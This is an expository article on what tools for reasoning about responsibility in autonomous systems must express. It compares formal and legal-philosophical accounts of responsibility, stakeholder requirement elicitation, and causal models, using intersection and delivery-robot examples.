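# Requirements for tools that reason about responsibility in autonomous systems

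## Responsibility-reasoning tools and the four forms of responsibility

A responsibility-reasoning tool is software that works out who is responsible for what when people and autonomous systems act together. Autonomous systems are devices or programs, such as driverless cars, crewless ships and surgical robots, that choose among actions without a person directing each step. When one of them has an accident, several parties could usually have made a difference. The owner, the manufacturer, a remote operator, the camera supplier and nearby drivers may all be responsible, but in different senses. The tool must specify which sense is meant and then compute the answer from an explicit model of the case.

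The model lists the agents, the actions open to each, the situations those actions lead to, and what each agent can observe. An agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses among actions in the model; the word implies no moral standing. Some questions also require the model to include assigned tasks and norms, which are rules that mark certain outcomes as undesirable and may attach a penalty. If the accident has already happened, the tool also needs a record of who did what, and in what order. The tool then produces a finding, such as "vehicle A could have avoided the crash and knew how". Some designs add a degree of responsibility, a number for one agent's share of responsibility for the outcome.

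*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a tool for reasoning about responsibility has to be able to express. A multiagent system is one in which several agents each choose their own actions. Computer scientists at the University of Southampton and Imperial College London wrote the article as part of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, supported it partly through the programme's Hub. The article is conceptual and presents no software or study, so the way to judge its distinctions is to try them on cases and see whether the answers make sense.

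Designers, operators and accident investigators might want a finding about responsibility for different reasons. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for designers in which only one of three software agents, agent A, can update a certain stored value. If A fails, neither of the others can correct the value. A responsibility check at design time would expose this, and the designer could give a second agent the same power, though the system would be somewhat less efficient. The operator of a mixed team, such as surgeons working with semi-autonomous robots, needs to know who holds the task at each stage because control passes back and forth. An accident investigator works backwards from a crash, using log files to determine which of the parties could have avoided it.

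The paper proposes decision support for regulators and courts, and disclaims any attempt to automate the judging. It argues that a society that automates its transport will need much more judicial labour and expertise if it examines every failure by hand. The paper gives no figures for this, and the size of the problem depends on how often autonomous vehicles crash and how many of the cases insurers would settle anyway.

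The machine itself could also use such a tool. A vehicle with a responsibility module would put a lower value on a fast route if it carried a risk of harm for which the vehicle might have to account. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) similarly suggests requiring the system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. The paper defines responsibility by a causal condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns the agent's knowledge.

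All of these uses rest on formal methods. A formal method describes a system in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that people can settle claims about the system by calculation or proof. In model checking, one such method, an engineer gives a program a model of the situations the system can be in and the actions that lead from one to the next. The engineer also specifies what to check, such as whether a vehicle can ensure that no crash ever happens. The program searches the whole model to determine whether it can, and if not, can often produce a sequence of events that shows why. The result is certain for the model, but it may not hold for the real vehicle if the engineer left out something relevant, such as a wet road.

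### Two vehicles at an intersection

The main example in the 2021 analysis is small enough to check by hand. Two autonomous vehicles, red and blue, arrive at an intersection, and each can go forward or stop. The model has five states. In q0, both vehicles are waiting. If both go forward, they crash (q1). If only red goes, it crosses while blue waits (q2). If only blue goes, it crosses while red waits (q3). From q2 or q3, the remaining vehicle can go forward to reach q4, where both have crossed safely. If no waiting vehicle goes forward, the state does not change.

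Forward-looking responsibility is the ability to bring about an outcome that has not yet happened. Here, ability means strategic ability, which an agent has over an outcome if it can secure or prevent that outcome whatever the others do. Suppose a designer asks who can make sure that both vehicles cross safely. Red cannot do this alone, because if it goes forward, blue may go forward too, and if it stops, blue may also stay stopped, so neither ever crosses. The same holds for blue. Together they can do it by crossing one after the other, so the pair is forward-looking responsible for safe passage, but neither vehicle is on its own.

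If the crash has happened, an agent is backward-looking responsible for it if that agent could have prevented it. To check this, the tool steps back through the history from q1 to q0 and looks for an agent with an action that would have ruled the crash out. Red had such an action, because if red stops there is no crash whatever blue does. Blue had one too, so each vehicle is individually backward-looking responsible. The two questions concern the same vehicles and the same first move, but their answers differ because being able to bring about an outcome is not the same as being able to prevent it.

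Yazdanpanah and colleagues also claim that if an outcome is possible, some group of agents can ensure it, and that if an avoidable outcome has occurred, some group is responsible for it. This is true of the intersection, where the two vehicles' choices determine everything that happens. It fails once the model includes a patch of ice that no agent controls, because even all the agents together may then be unable to guarantee safe passage. The modeller has to decide how to represent chance, and that decision can determine whether anyone is responsible.

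### Adding knowledge, tasks and norms

Backward-looking responsibility does not depend on what the agents knew, what anyone had asked them to do, or whether the outcome was bad. Adding these factors gives the analysis its other three forms.

An agent is blameworthy for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome and knew enough to do so. This knowledge is harder to verify than the ability to avoid the outcome. Investigators may be unable to inspect a vehicle's internal state because of privacy or because the manufacturer sealed the component, and in a group, the relevant knowledge may be spread among the members.

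Accountability also involves an assigned task. Suppose a third vehicle, green, is carrying goods with a delivery deadline. If green could have met the deadline but misses it, it has to account for the delay. Whether green is accountable also depends on the procedure that assigned the task. If the dispatcher gave green a job that no vehicle could finish in time, the dispatcher is at fault. Delegating a task does not remove all accountability for it. A firm that delegates a delivery to an unsuitable contractor may have to answer for choosing that contractor, while the contractor answers for the late parcel.

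Sanctionability also depends on a norm. In this example, two pedestrians, Alice and Bob, are now at the intersection, and a norm requires vehicles to avoid hitting pedestrians, with a penalty of 100,000 dollars for a violation. If blue hits Alice, the tool checks whether blue could have complied with the norm before it assigns the penalty. Philosophers call this condition avoidance potential. If blue could not have avoided her, it caused the injury but is not sanctionable for it.

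The article's summary table ties each form to the conditions that a formal framework must be able to represent:

| Form | Strategic | Epistemic | Task-oriented | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | ✓ | — | — | — |
| Blameworthiness | ✓ | ✓ | — | — |
| Accountability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | — |
| Sanctionability | ✓ | ✓ | — | ✓ |

"Strategic" refers to what the agents can bring about or prevent, and "epistemic" to what they know. Sanctionability does not include accountability, even though the first three rows look cumulative. A vehicle can break a traffic rule without failing any task, or miss a deadline without breaking a rule. The table is also a little stricter than some of the text around it. The article first introduces accountability as requiring only that the agent was able to do the task and had it assigned, and adds the epistemic condition later. Anyone who writes a specification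 from this article should decide which version they mean, because a delivery robot that could have met its deadline by taking a side street it did not know about is accountable only under the version without the epistemic condition.

Two of the examples show where the definitions need more work. In one, blue has to collect a passenger on the far side, and waiting for Alice to cross makes it late. In a purely strategic sense, blue could have been on time by driving on. A tool that ignores norms when it tests accountability would therefore hold blue accountable for being late, even though driving on would have endangered Alice. The authors recognize this dilemma and conclude that the model must explicitly represent values such as safety. In practice, this seems to mean that an accountability check should consider only permitted actions when determining what the agent could have done. That is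 still not enough when every option breaks some norm, as when a car can avoid one pedestrian only by swerving into another. In 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues proposed ranking the norms for such cases, but they treat the problem as open.

In the other example, green hits Alice and blue then passes through. Blue would have hit her if green had not got there first. Under the paper's definition, green and blue are sanctionable as a group, because only the two together could have spared her. This is an odd result to present to a court, since blue touched nobody. The definition concerns who could have prevented the harm, and here that group includes blue as well as green, which did the harm. How to divide a group's responsibility among its members is a separate problem with its own literature.

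### What red has to know

Yazdanpanah and colleagues judge the two-vehicle crash twice in the same article and reach conflicting verdicts. When they introduce blameworthiness, they suppose that red cannot judge blue's speed accurately and so does not know that going forward will end in a crash. Red is then responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. Later, using the state diagram, they find both vehicles blameworthy. The diagram includes limits on perception. Blue cannot distinguish q0 from q2, so it cannot tell whether red has already crossed, and red cannot distinguish q0 from q3. Still, each vehicle could have prevented the crash by following a rule of stopping in both states it cannot tell apart.

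The acquittal depends on foresight, meaning whether red knew that its action would cause a crash. The finding of blame depends on something closer to know-how, meaning whether red had an option that would have avoided the crash in every situation it could not rule out. Red can have know-how without foresight. If it does not know blue's speed, it cannot predict what going forward will do, but stopping is safe whether blue is fast or slow. The disagreement therefore does not arise because the diagram omits blue's speed. If the diagram included a fast and a slow version of q0 that red could not tell apart, red would still have know-how.

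Neither idea works well alone. If foresight means certainty, nobody is ever blameworthy for this crash, because the result of going forward depends on what the other vehicle does in the same instant, which no sensor reveals. Under know-how, both vehicles are always blameworthy, because the model contains a perfectly safe action with no downside. Such actions are rare on real roads, where a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind or delay a passenger who needs a hospital.

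The know-how standard also gives an answer that probably conflicts with a 2022 paper by the same researchers. The paper borrows an example from Chockler and Halpern, two computer scientists who work on causation, in which a child plays with a pistol and kills her father. It describes her as responsible but not necessarily blameworthy, since she may not know what a pistol can do. But leaving the pistol alone would have kept him alive in every situation she could not rule out, so she is blameworthy by the same standard as red and blue.

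The 2021 definition is based on know-how. A group is blameworthy only if, given its imperfect information, it had actions available that would effectively avoid the outcome. "Only if" makes this a necessary condition, which leaves room for a separate foresight condition, but the verdict on the crash treats it as sufficient. A specification would be better if it kept the two checks separate and required the finding to state the result of each. "Red could not foresee the crash but had a safe option that it could have recognised" is clumsier than "red is blameworthy", but more useful to an investigator. The paper also says that knowing a strategy should include knowing how likely it is to succeed. That points to a graded test that considers how probable a crash was on red's evidence and what the downsides of stopping would have been.

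The limits on perception also affect the forward-looking finding, though the article does not discuss this. Red and blue together can cross safely, but not if each must act only on what it currently sees, and so must do the same thing in states it cannot tell apart. If red goes first while blue stops, the state becomes q2. Blue cannot tell q2 from q0, where its rule is to stop, so it keeps stopping. If blue goes first, red gets stuck in q3 for the same reason. A message from red that it is across would solve the problem, as would an agreed order with a count of turns.

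The analysis can distinguish three kinds of group knowledge about a strategy. It may be common knowledge (everyone knows that it works, and they have all communicated this), everyone may know it without knowing that the others do, or the group may have only distributed knowledge, so that members could identify the strategy if they pooled what they know. Vehicles from one manufacturer can perhaps pool their knowledge routinely, but in open traffic messages get lost, formats do not match, and some senders lie. The first row of the table has no epistemic tick, so a tool built to that row would report that the pair can ensure safe passage even where they cannot pool their knowledge. A designer who uses that finding as a safety argument needs the knowledge check for the first row too.

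### Causal, role, legal and moral responsibility

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which is almost the same as "A is responsible for ϕ" in the 2021 analysis. It takes its four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The team, from the University of York, includes lawyers, a philosopher and computer scientists.

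Causal responsibility means being a cause of an occurrence, though not necessarily the only or main one. The York team suggests the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that attach to a position. These duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Liability for negligence, the most commonly used civil wrong in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind within the duty's scope. Most crimes require prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention or recklessness.

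Moral responsibility has two layers. An occurrence is attributable to an actor who caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The actor is morally accountable if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others may expect.

The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Form in the 2021 analysis | Nearest Hart-style sense | Main difference |
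|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking responsibility | Role-responsibility | A power to bring something about, against a duty to do so |
| Backward-looking responsibility | Causal responsibility | Could have prevented the outcome, against contributed to it |
| Blameworthiness | Moral attributability | Had a recognisable way out, against could reasonably have foreseen |
| Accountability | Failure in an assigned task | No moral duty needed |
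| Sanctionability | Legal liability | No separate test of causation, duty of care or intention |

"Accountability" is the term most likely to be misunderstood. In the 2021 analysis, it concerns a task that was not done, so a vehicle can be accountable for a late parcel. For Porter and colleagues, moral accountability means deserving resentment, blame or a demand for apology. If a tool prints "the operator is accountable", a reader who has this moral meaning in mind will see an accusation that the tool's designers may not have intended.

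The York team's worked case shows a substantive difference between the two schemes. A remote operator steering a crewless cargo ship sees that it is about to hit a crewed vessel, but the link fails before the operator can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt covers its cameras, its collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other vessel in time, and several seafarers die. Under both schemes, the operator is not responsible for failing to send the command, since the operator had no means of sending it. But the York team also asks whether the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew, and treats that omission as possible grounds for moral responsibility. Under the strategic definition, an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The omission therefore doesn't make the operator individually responsible,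 because the crew would still have had to react to the alarm in time. At most, the operator and the crew are responsible as a group. People are often blamed for failing to make harm less likely, and an all-or-nothing test of ability misses that kind of blame.

An advantage of the strategic scheme is that a computer can run it, whereas the York notation is informal. The notation helps people draw the network of actors and duties and argue about each link, but it leaves the judgement to them. Porter and colleagues also caution that causing harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability and for moral attributability, and that holding a duty is necessary but not sufficient for liability. Anyone applying a finding outside the laboratory should interpret the ticks in the 2021 table with the same caution.

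### Whether a machine can be blamed

In the intersection example, the findings apply to the vehicles themselves. Red is blameworthy and blue is sanctionable. An obvious objection is that ability plus knowledge does not amount to moral blame. If red had the right of way and blue jumped the lights, both could still have stopped and both would have known how. The definition would make them equally blameworthy, although most people would blame only blue. Yazdanpanah and colleagues partly accept this when they say that a blameworthy agent has not necessarily failed a task or broken a norm. But "blameworthy" is then a technical term, closer in meaning to "had a recognisable way to avoid this" than to anything that would justify indignation.

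Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be legally or morally responsible for anything. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and on the dominant view in philosophy they are not moral agents. Porter and colleagues' own reason is that AI systems do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose not to act as they do. An earlier version of the paper, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), reviews other reasons in the literature, which include that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, and the capacity to act for reasons of their own. It also raises the problem that whatever rules out machines ought to rule out corporations too, if a corporation is an entity over and above its members. It responds by treating a company's moral agency as the combined agency of the people in it, who can choose and understand.

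Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2022) argue that the maxim "whoever acts through another acts himself" no longer settles a case when the owner gives no direct instructions and the driver is not in full control. A judge then has to look at manufacturers, designers of decision-making components and whoever runs the infrastructure. They do not propose treating the artefact itself as liable.

The reply is fair as far as it goes, but in the same passage they call it reasonable that "any involved agent with a degree of autonomy takes a degree of liability", and an autonomous vehicle fits that description. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same sentence, with "blameworthiness" in place of "liability". It also offers the most plausible reading of what a penalty for a machine could mean. According to the paper, retribution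 is meaningless for an artificial agent and imprisonment has no effect on one. A sanction serves to steer behaviour, and a degree of blameworthiness could serve as a training signal, for instance by adjusting the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the scores its actions receive.

In the earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues report a similar minority view that machines can be responsible in a limited sense and that people "sanction" them through control, training and management. One can accept these practices without describing them in terms of responsibility and sanction. An engineer who retrains a vehicle after a crash has corrected a fault, and nobody need think that the vehicle deserved it. Porter and colleagues also warn that talk of passing moral duties to machines gives companies and officials a way to reduce their own, and a printed finding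 that "vehicle blue is sanctionable" could help them do so.

The York notation guards against this by marking machine outputs with an asterisk, as decisions*, actions* and omissions*, to show readers that an inquiry into liability or moral responsibility cannot stop there. A responsibility-reasoning tool could do the same by recording whether each agent is a person, an institution or a machine, and by not ending an inquiry at a machine. "Blue could have stopped and had the information to do so" would then be an intermediate result, and the tool would go on to determine who designed, approved, maintained or deployed blue, and what each of them could have done and known.

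## Collecting requirements from the people who will use the tool or be judged by it

Yazdanpanah and colleagues took the four forms of responsibility in their 2021 analysis from moral philosophy and the theory of multiagent systems. They interviewed nobody for it, and their 2022 paper on the subject is a position paper. Theory is a reasonable way to work out what a tool must be able to express. But a designer also has to know which questions an injured person will ask, which outcomes people count as harm, and whether an engineer can read the result, and finding this out requires asking people.

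There seems to be no published study in which operators, investigators or injured people used a tool for reasoning about responsibility, and none that asked accident investigators what they would want from one. The nearest evidence comes from research on answerability, from interviews with developers and drivers, and from surveys of engineers about formal methods.

### What affected people and practitioners say

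Answerability means that somebody has to answer for an act to the people it affects. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers to help make autonomous systems more responsible* (2021) describes it as a wider set of practices than explaining a program's output or satisfying the law. An answer may be an explanation, an apology, a promise to change or an offer of compensation.

*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Edinburgh team's fieldwork in health, finance and government, which included 12 scoping conversations, 13 interviews and four focus groups of eight people, one group for each sector and one for the public. The interviewees included clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. People wanted to know how a system works, why it acted as it did, and who else relies on it. Patients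 wanted to know whether their own clinician used the system often and whether patients like them depended on it. People would accept answers from the system itself when little was at stake, provided the answers were accurate, concise and open to follow-up questions. The team calls these findings tentative and does not say how many people held each view, so they are more useful as questions to try on other groups than as a measure of what most people want.

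None of the four forms covers the question about who else relies on the system. That question concerns trust before anything has gone wrong, and a model of who could have prevented an accident cannot answer it. *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability* (2025), the later article on the four focus groups, adds that people often need answers about future actions and about how an organisation's values enter a system. Forward-looking responsibility covers part of the need for answers about future actions, because a tool can work out who can now prevent a repeat.

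The article also found that the public and professionals disagreed about what counts as harm. This matters for a responsibility-reasoning tool because somebody has to choose the outcome that each finding is about. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real patient, Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her opioid medication because an automated system had given her a high addiction score. The system had counted her sick dogs' prescriptions as hers. If the hospital enters "patient becomes addicted" as the outcome to avoid, the tool will find that everyone did well. Kathryn would instead enter "patient in pain loses her treatment". Even with that outcome, it is hard to say who should answer her, because the hospital had bought the system from a company, while pharmacies, other healthcare providers and the state supplied the data.

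Keküllüoğlu and colleagues built a chatbot to put people like Kathryn in touch with someone who can answer. It is perhaps the closest thing to a responsibility-reasoning tool developed from interviews, but it follows an organisation's own list of roles and does not compute who could have prevented what. They demonstrated it on a scripted version of Kathryn's case and left workshops with companies for later.

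Developers tend to see responsibility differently from the people their systems affect. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports interviews in which developers were committed to preventing harm but passed the main responsibility to their users. They saw their own responsibility mostly as meeting contracts, customers' expectations and regulations. A designer who interviewed only such developers would probably build a tool that checks whether the user followed the manual.

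*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites interviews that Suryana and colleagues conducted with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. The drivers described gaps between what they expected and what the car did, and they did not consistently follow the operating protocols. A tool that models every driver as knowing the manual will find too many of them blameworthy, because some lack that knowledge.

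### Why engineers do or do not use formal methods

A responsibility-reasoning tool built on formal methods will face the same barriers that keep engineers from using those methods. Davis (2013), in *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, surveyed 31 people from nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the US Army, with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The main barriers, according to a summary titled *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, were education, tools and the industrial environment, which includes contracts, schedules and staff changes. That survey is old and small. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found a growing intention to use formal methods, though people who intend to use a method may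 not end up using it.

More recent work does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Chiari (2025), in a study of companies that use the Dezyne framework, writes that it is still unsettled whether formal methods scale or are easy to integrate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a five-day workshop with 30 participants, notes that academics already know techniques for some of the challenges it lists that practitioners do not regularly use.

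Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) report the most detailed interviews in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. Deductive verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. They interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions for about an hour each, and excluded one interview because the interviewee lacked experience with the method. Of the remaining 29 interviewees, 22 named the criticality of the software as a key criterion for when verification is useful. Ten mentioned the balance of costs and benefits, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Eleven said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them.

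That last result matters most here. "The tool shall identify who is to blame" is not a well-defined requirement, and choosing different software will not make it one. Four of the 29 also said that verification suits software that does not change much. Traffic rules and staff rotas change, so whoever maintains a responsibility-reasoning tool would have to keep updating its model.

The sample leans towards enthusiasts. Seventeen of the 30 help to develop tools that they use, and only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. If even these people find the method laborious, ordinary engineering teams are unlikely to find it less so. However, a responsibility-reasoning tool may rely on model checking, which automates more of the work, so the complaints about writing proofs may not apply.

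Complaints about reading the output of verification tools probably apply to responsibility tools too. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) worked with engineers at Bosch on counterexamples, the event sequences that a model checker prints when a requirement fails. According to the abstract, reproduced in Never Work in Theory's *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), the engineers had difficulty with formal notation and with interpreting results. They were more comfortable with an explained counterexample than with the raw output. The experiment tested one group before and after, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, a responsibility tool should not require an injured pedestrian to read raw counterexamples that Bosch engineers find difficult.

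### Building a responsibility model

The software engineer Ian Sommerville and colleagues developed responsibility modelling for sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and machines act together under shared rules. The models treat each responsibility as a duty and link it to its holder and to the resources, such as information or equipment, that the holder needs to carry it out.

Suppose a company runs small robots that deliver groceries along pavements. Operators watch them from a control room, a contractor repairs them, and shop staff load them. An analyst could build the model as follows.

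1. List the people involved at each stage, from design to repair. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a matrix for this, with stakeholders along one side and stages of an AI system's life along the other. The researchers left the cells blank, because levels of responsibility differ from system to system, but asked more interview questions where they expected a stakeholder to be heavily involved. For the robots, the matrix needs an entry for pedestrians, who have no contract with anyone.
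2. Ask each person to describe a particular incident, such as the last time a robot got stuck, and who did what. People describing an incident mention duties that no job description contains.
3. Write each duty as a state that someone must bring about, keep up or avoid. "Look after the robots" is too vague. "Move a robot that blocks the pavement" will do.
4. Attach a holder and the resources. To move a blocked robot, an operator needs an alert, a working video link and a command that the robot will obey.
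5. Check the model for duties that are unassigned, duplicated or overloaded.
6. Ask several people separately who holds each duty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats inconsistent answers to such questions as evidence that the organisation has no shared model of responsibility. Its subject is software that writes code, and it admits that research on accountability in organisations using such agents is thin, but the check costs little and applies as well to a control room.

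At the robot company, the check for unassigned duties might show that nobody is responsible for moving a robot that has lost its radio link. A duplicated duty is one that two parties hold with no agreement on who acts first. If the operator and the shop staff must both clear a robot from the shop's doorway, each may wait for the other.

The overload check is simple arithmetic. If one operator watches 20 robots, each robot raises three alerts an hour, and each alert takes 90 seconds to handle, the operator has 90 minutes of work every hour. Some alerts will go unanswered however hard the operator tries, so the operator cannot be accountable for all of them. The company has to reduce the load or move the duty to someone who can carry it out.

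### Eliciting rules of conduct

The robots also need rules about how to behave around people, and many of the people who know these rules best are not engineers. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) discuss social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Writing about emergency response, they argue that designers should build such rules in from the start because adding them later does not work well in such varied settings. They also show why existing rules are hard to program. The UK Highway Code, for example, tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. An instructor can teach a learner what counts as cutting in, but a machine needs it specified as a distance or a time.

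Analysts usually write a SLEEC rule in the form "when this happens, the system does that, unless there is an exception". The analyst can start the interview with a situation, for example by asking a wheelchair user about the last time something blocked the pavement. The analyst turns the account into a trigger and a response, then finds the exceptions by asking when that response would be wrong. An engineer checks that the robot can detect the trigger. Finally, the analyst reads the rule back to the interviewee with a few invented cases and asks whether the outcomes are right.

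Two projects in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* used similar methods, though neither concerned responsibility. For DAISY, a hospital triage system, clinicians specified the rules that suggest diagnoses and tests, and they kept the final judgement. Another team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grabs debris in space, using a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. Physical tests then exposed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation, so invented cases cannot replace observing a robot on an actual pavement.

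Once the rules are in a fixed form, software can look for conflicts. Suppose the interviews about the delivery robot produced these two rules:

- When a person is within one metre, the robot stays still.
- When the robot blocks the pavement, it clears the way within ten seconds.

A safety engineer supplied the first rule and a wheelchair user supplied the second. Each seems sensible, and on most journeys the robot can follow both. They conflict when the robot is blocking the pavement and a wheelchair user waits just in front of it for ten seconds. The first rule requires the robot to stay still the whole time, so it remains in the way and after ten seconds has broken the second rule. A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a set of logical statements, can find this case automatically and report it as a sequence of events.

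The analyst has to give the solver even the obvious fact that a robot standing still does not get out of the way. Without that fact, the two rules allow for a robot that is standing still and has also cleared the pavement, so the solver would report no conflict. When a solver reports no conflict, it may therefore be only because the analyst left out a fact.

One repair is to let the robot back away slowly when it blocks someone's path, but another person may be behind it. The stakeholders have to decide whether the robot should then stay put, play a warning and call the operator, or do something else. Each repair inconveniences somebody, so a programmer shouldn't choose one alone. If nobody resolves the conflict, a tool that tests sanctionability will have to report that the robot could not have obeyed both rules.

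### Requirements for the delivery robot

Suppose a robot loses its way at dusk and stops across the pavement. It sends an alert, but the operator is busy with another robot. Four minutes later a pedestrian with poor eyesight falls over it and breaks her wrist. The table lists questions that the operator, the pedestrian and an investigator might ask, along with requirements based on them that a buyer could test before accepting the tool. The questions are invented, and real interviews might well replace some of them.

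| Who asks, and what | Form of responsibility | Evidence needed | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: "Am I the only one who can move this robot now?" | Forward-looking, with a knowledge check | Working links, who can send commands, what each screen shows | Cut the links one at a time. The tool names the remaining operator, then nobody. |
| Operator: "Could I have dealt with this alert, given the others?" | Accountability | Assigned duties, times of all alerts, handling times | Run two logs that differ only in workload. The tool finds the operator accountable in the quiet one, and in the overloaded one points to whoever set the workload. |
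| Pedestrian: "Who could have moved it, and did they know it was there?" | Backward-looking responsibility and blameworthiness | Robot's position, available commands, alerts received | Delete the alert and every other sign of the blockage. The result for ability stays the same, and the result for knowledge changes. |
| Pedestrian: "Did anyone break a rule?" | Sanctionability | Rules in force that day, permitted actions | Lawyers write ten cases with agreed answers, one with an unavoidable conflict. The tool matches all ten and reports the conflict. |
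| Pedestrian: "Who will stop this happening again?" | Forward-looking | The company's changes to duties and equipment | Replay the accident with the changes in place. The tool names who can now prevent the fall, or says that nobody can. |
| Investigator: "Who could have prevented the fall, alone or together?" | Backward-looking, individual and group | Matched logs from the robot, control room and contractor | Use a case where an operator must release the brake while a shop worker pushes. The tool names the pair and neither person alone. |
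| Investigator: "Does the answer depend on a doubtful clock?" | Any form | Known timing errors in each log | Shift the times within those errors. The tool flags every finding that changes. |

The two questions about the alert show why the evidence column should be filled in before the software is built. The control room might record when an alert arrived but not what else the operator was doing. The tool could then answer the pedestrian's question about knowledge but not the operator's question about workload, so its output would include only the evidence that counts against the operator.

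### How elicitation goes wrong

In the example, the wheelchair user's rule gets the robot to clear the way for someone who waits in front of it, but doesn't help a person who cannot see the robot. Nobody with poor eyesight took part, so nobody asked for a light or a sound on a stationary robot, and the solver had no such rule to check. Workshops of experts can easily leave such gaps. In *Trust Me?*, McGarry reports on a workshop of people from industry and academia, which found that trust depends on relationships among many parties. A pedestrian who has never heard of the company is one of those parties but is unlikely to be invited to such a workshop.

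As a precaution, the analyst can go through past accidents and complaints and check, for each person harmed, whether the interviews included anyone in a similar position. The analyst also has to repeat some of the work when the robots move to a new city, because behaviour acceptable in one culture or at one time may be unacceptable in another, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues note.

Elicitation can also fail when everyone takes part, if they agree on the wording of a requirement but understand it differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) observes that English has only a few words, such as "blame" and "responsibility", for a group of related notions. Suppose the company, the operators and the builders of the tool all accept the requirement "the tool shall identify the person responsible for a stationary robot". The company means the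 operator on duty. The builders, who have read the 2021 analysis, mean whoever can move the robot. An injured pedestrian who later reads the finding may take it to name whoever is at fault.

When the operator on duty is also the person who can move the robot, an interview won't show whether people use "responsible" to mean having the duty to move it or being able to. An interviewer can find out by describing a case in which the operator's link is dead and a repair engineer is standing beside the robot with a release key. Asked who is responsible, the company's manager will probably name the operator, and the builders will name the engineer. The requirement then has to be split in two, one for the person who has the duty and one for the person who is able to act, and neither should use the word "responsible" on its own.

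## Choosing a formal framework that can express the requirements

A requirement that separates who has a duty from who is able to act is useful only if the tool's formal language can express both. The four main candidates are structural causal models, strategic logics, STIT logics and temporal logic on finite traces. All four connect both vehicles with the crash at the intersection, but they differ when one vehicle arrives second, lacks some information or has a deadline to meet. Cases like these are therefore a good way to choose between them.

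### Structural causal models

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition of what counts as a cause of a particular event. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys its use in checking software.

A model M consists of variables and equations. A context u gives the values of outside factors in the situation at hand, and the equations work out everything else. For the crash, let R = 1 mean that red goes forward and B = 1 that blue does. The equation C = R ∧ B makes a crash happen exactly when both go, and the context sets R and B to 1. Halpern and Pearl count X = x as a cause of an outcome φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

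- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2: some intervention [X ← x′] makes φ false. An intervention gives X a new value by hand and lets the equations work out what follows.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

The intervention [R ← 0] gives C = 0, so red's going forward is a cause of the crash, and so is blue's.

This simple form of AC2 fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. If green hits Alice, and blue, close behind, would have hit her otherwise, cancelling green's move does not save her. The modified definition lets the test hold other variables at their actual values. If the model has a variable for whether each vehicle hit Alice, the test can hold fixed the fact that blue did not hit her and cancel green's move. Alice is then unharmed, so green's move is a cause. No such test works for blue, because green hits her whatever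 blue does. Most people would expect this answer, but the strategic definition does not give it, and instead makes green and blue responsible as a group.

The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, though. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) applies Chockler and Halpern's 2004 extension of the theory to a similar accident, in which blue hits Alice just before red reaches her. It finds each vehicle half responsible, but its model has no variable for which vehicle hit her. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. It reports that the causal literature regards a model without that variable as naive, and that a better model gives full responsibility to the child whose rock arrives first. An investigator should therefore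 ask for the list of variables before relying on the verdict.

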